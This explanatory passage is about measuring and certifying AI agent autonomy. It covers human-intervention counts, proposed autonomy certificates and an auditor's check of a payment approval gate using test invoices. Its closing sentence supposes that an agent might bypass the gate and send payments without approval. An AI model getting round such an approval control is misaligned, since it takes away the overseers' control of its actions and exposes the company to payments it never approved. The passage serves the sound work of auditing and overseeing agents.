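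*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a related measure. It counts the human interventions an agent needs on the tasks it completes, and the tasks it can complete with none. The researchers counted the actions that software couldn't clear under a security policy and assumed that a person would approve them, so they didn't test real reviewers. Such measures are still unusual. Lassiter and Bent found in September 2026 that most evaluations of autonomy relied on capability tests.

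Feng and colleagues propose using assisted evaluations to support autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an independent body a working agent and a written case, supported by evidence, that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could then read. A change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate, although a minor change might need only a quick review.

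These certificates are still a proposal. Feng and colleagues suggest the UK AI Security Institute and METR as possible issuers but don't report that either has agreed. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes its own certificates for agents, acknowledges that it still lacks a specified set of attack tests and a standard certificate format. Code inspection has been piloted on ten applications, while Feng and colleagues have only outlined their assisted evaluation.

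Better tests also couldn't keep a certificate accurate after a customer changed the agent's permissions. A developer might obtain a certificate for a semi-autonomous agent, and a customer might then click "always allow" on the payment tool. Testing alone can't prove that an agent never exceeds its level either, just as 3,000 correct payments don't prove an error rate of zero. If ordinary software holds the payments, reading its rule provides stronger evidence than any number of trials.

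An auditor at the invoice company can already combine these methods without a certificate. She can read the gate's code and live settings, then submit harmless test invoices for 4,999 and 5,000 euros and leave both unanswered. If the agent is semi-autonomous as claimed, only the smaller payment will go out. She should then compare the bank's list of large payments with the approval records, because a payment without an approval would mean that the agent, or someone using its account, has bypassed the gate.
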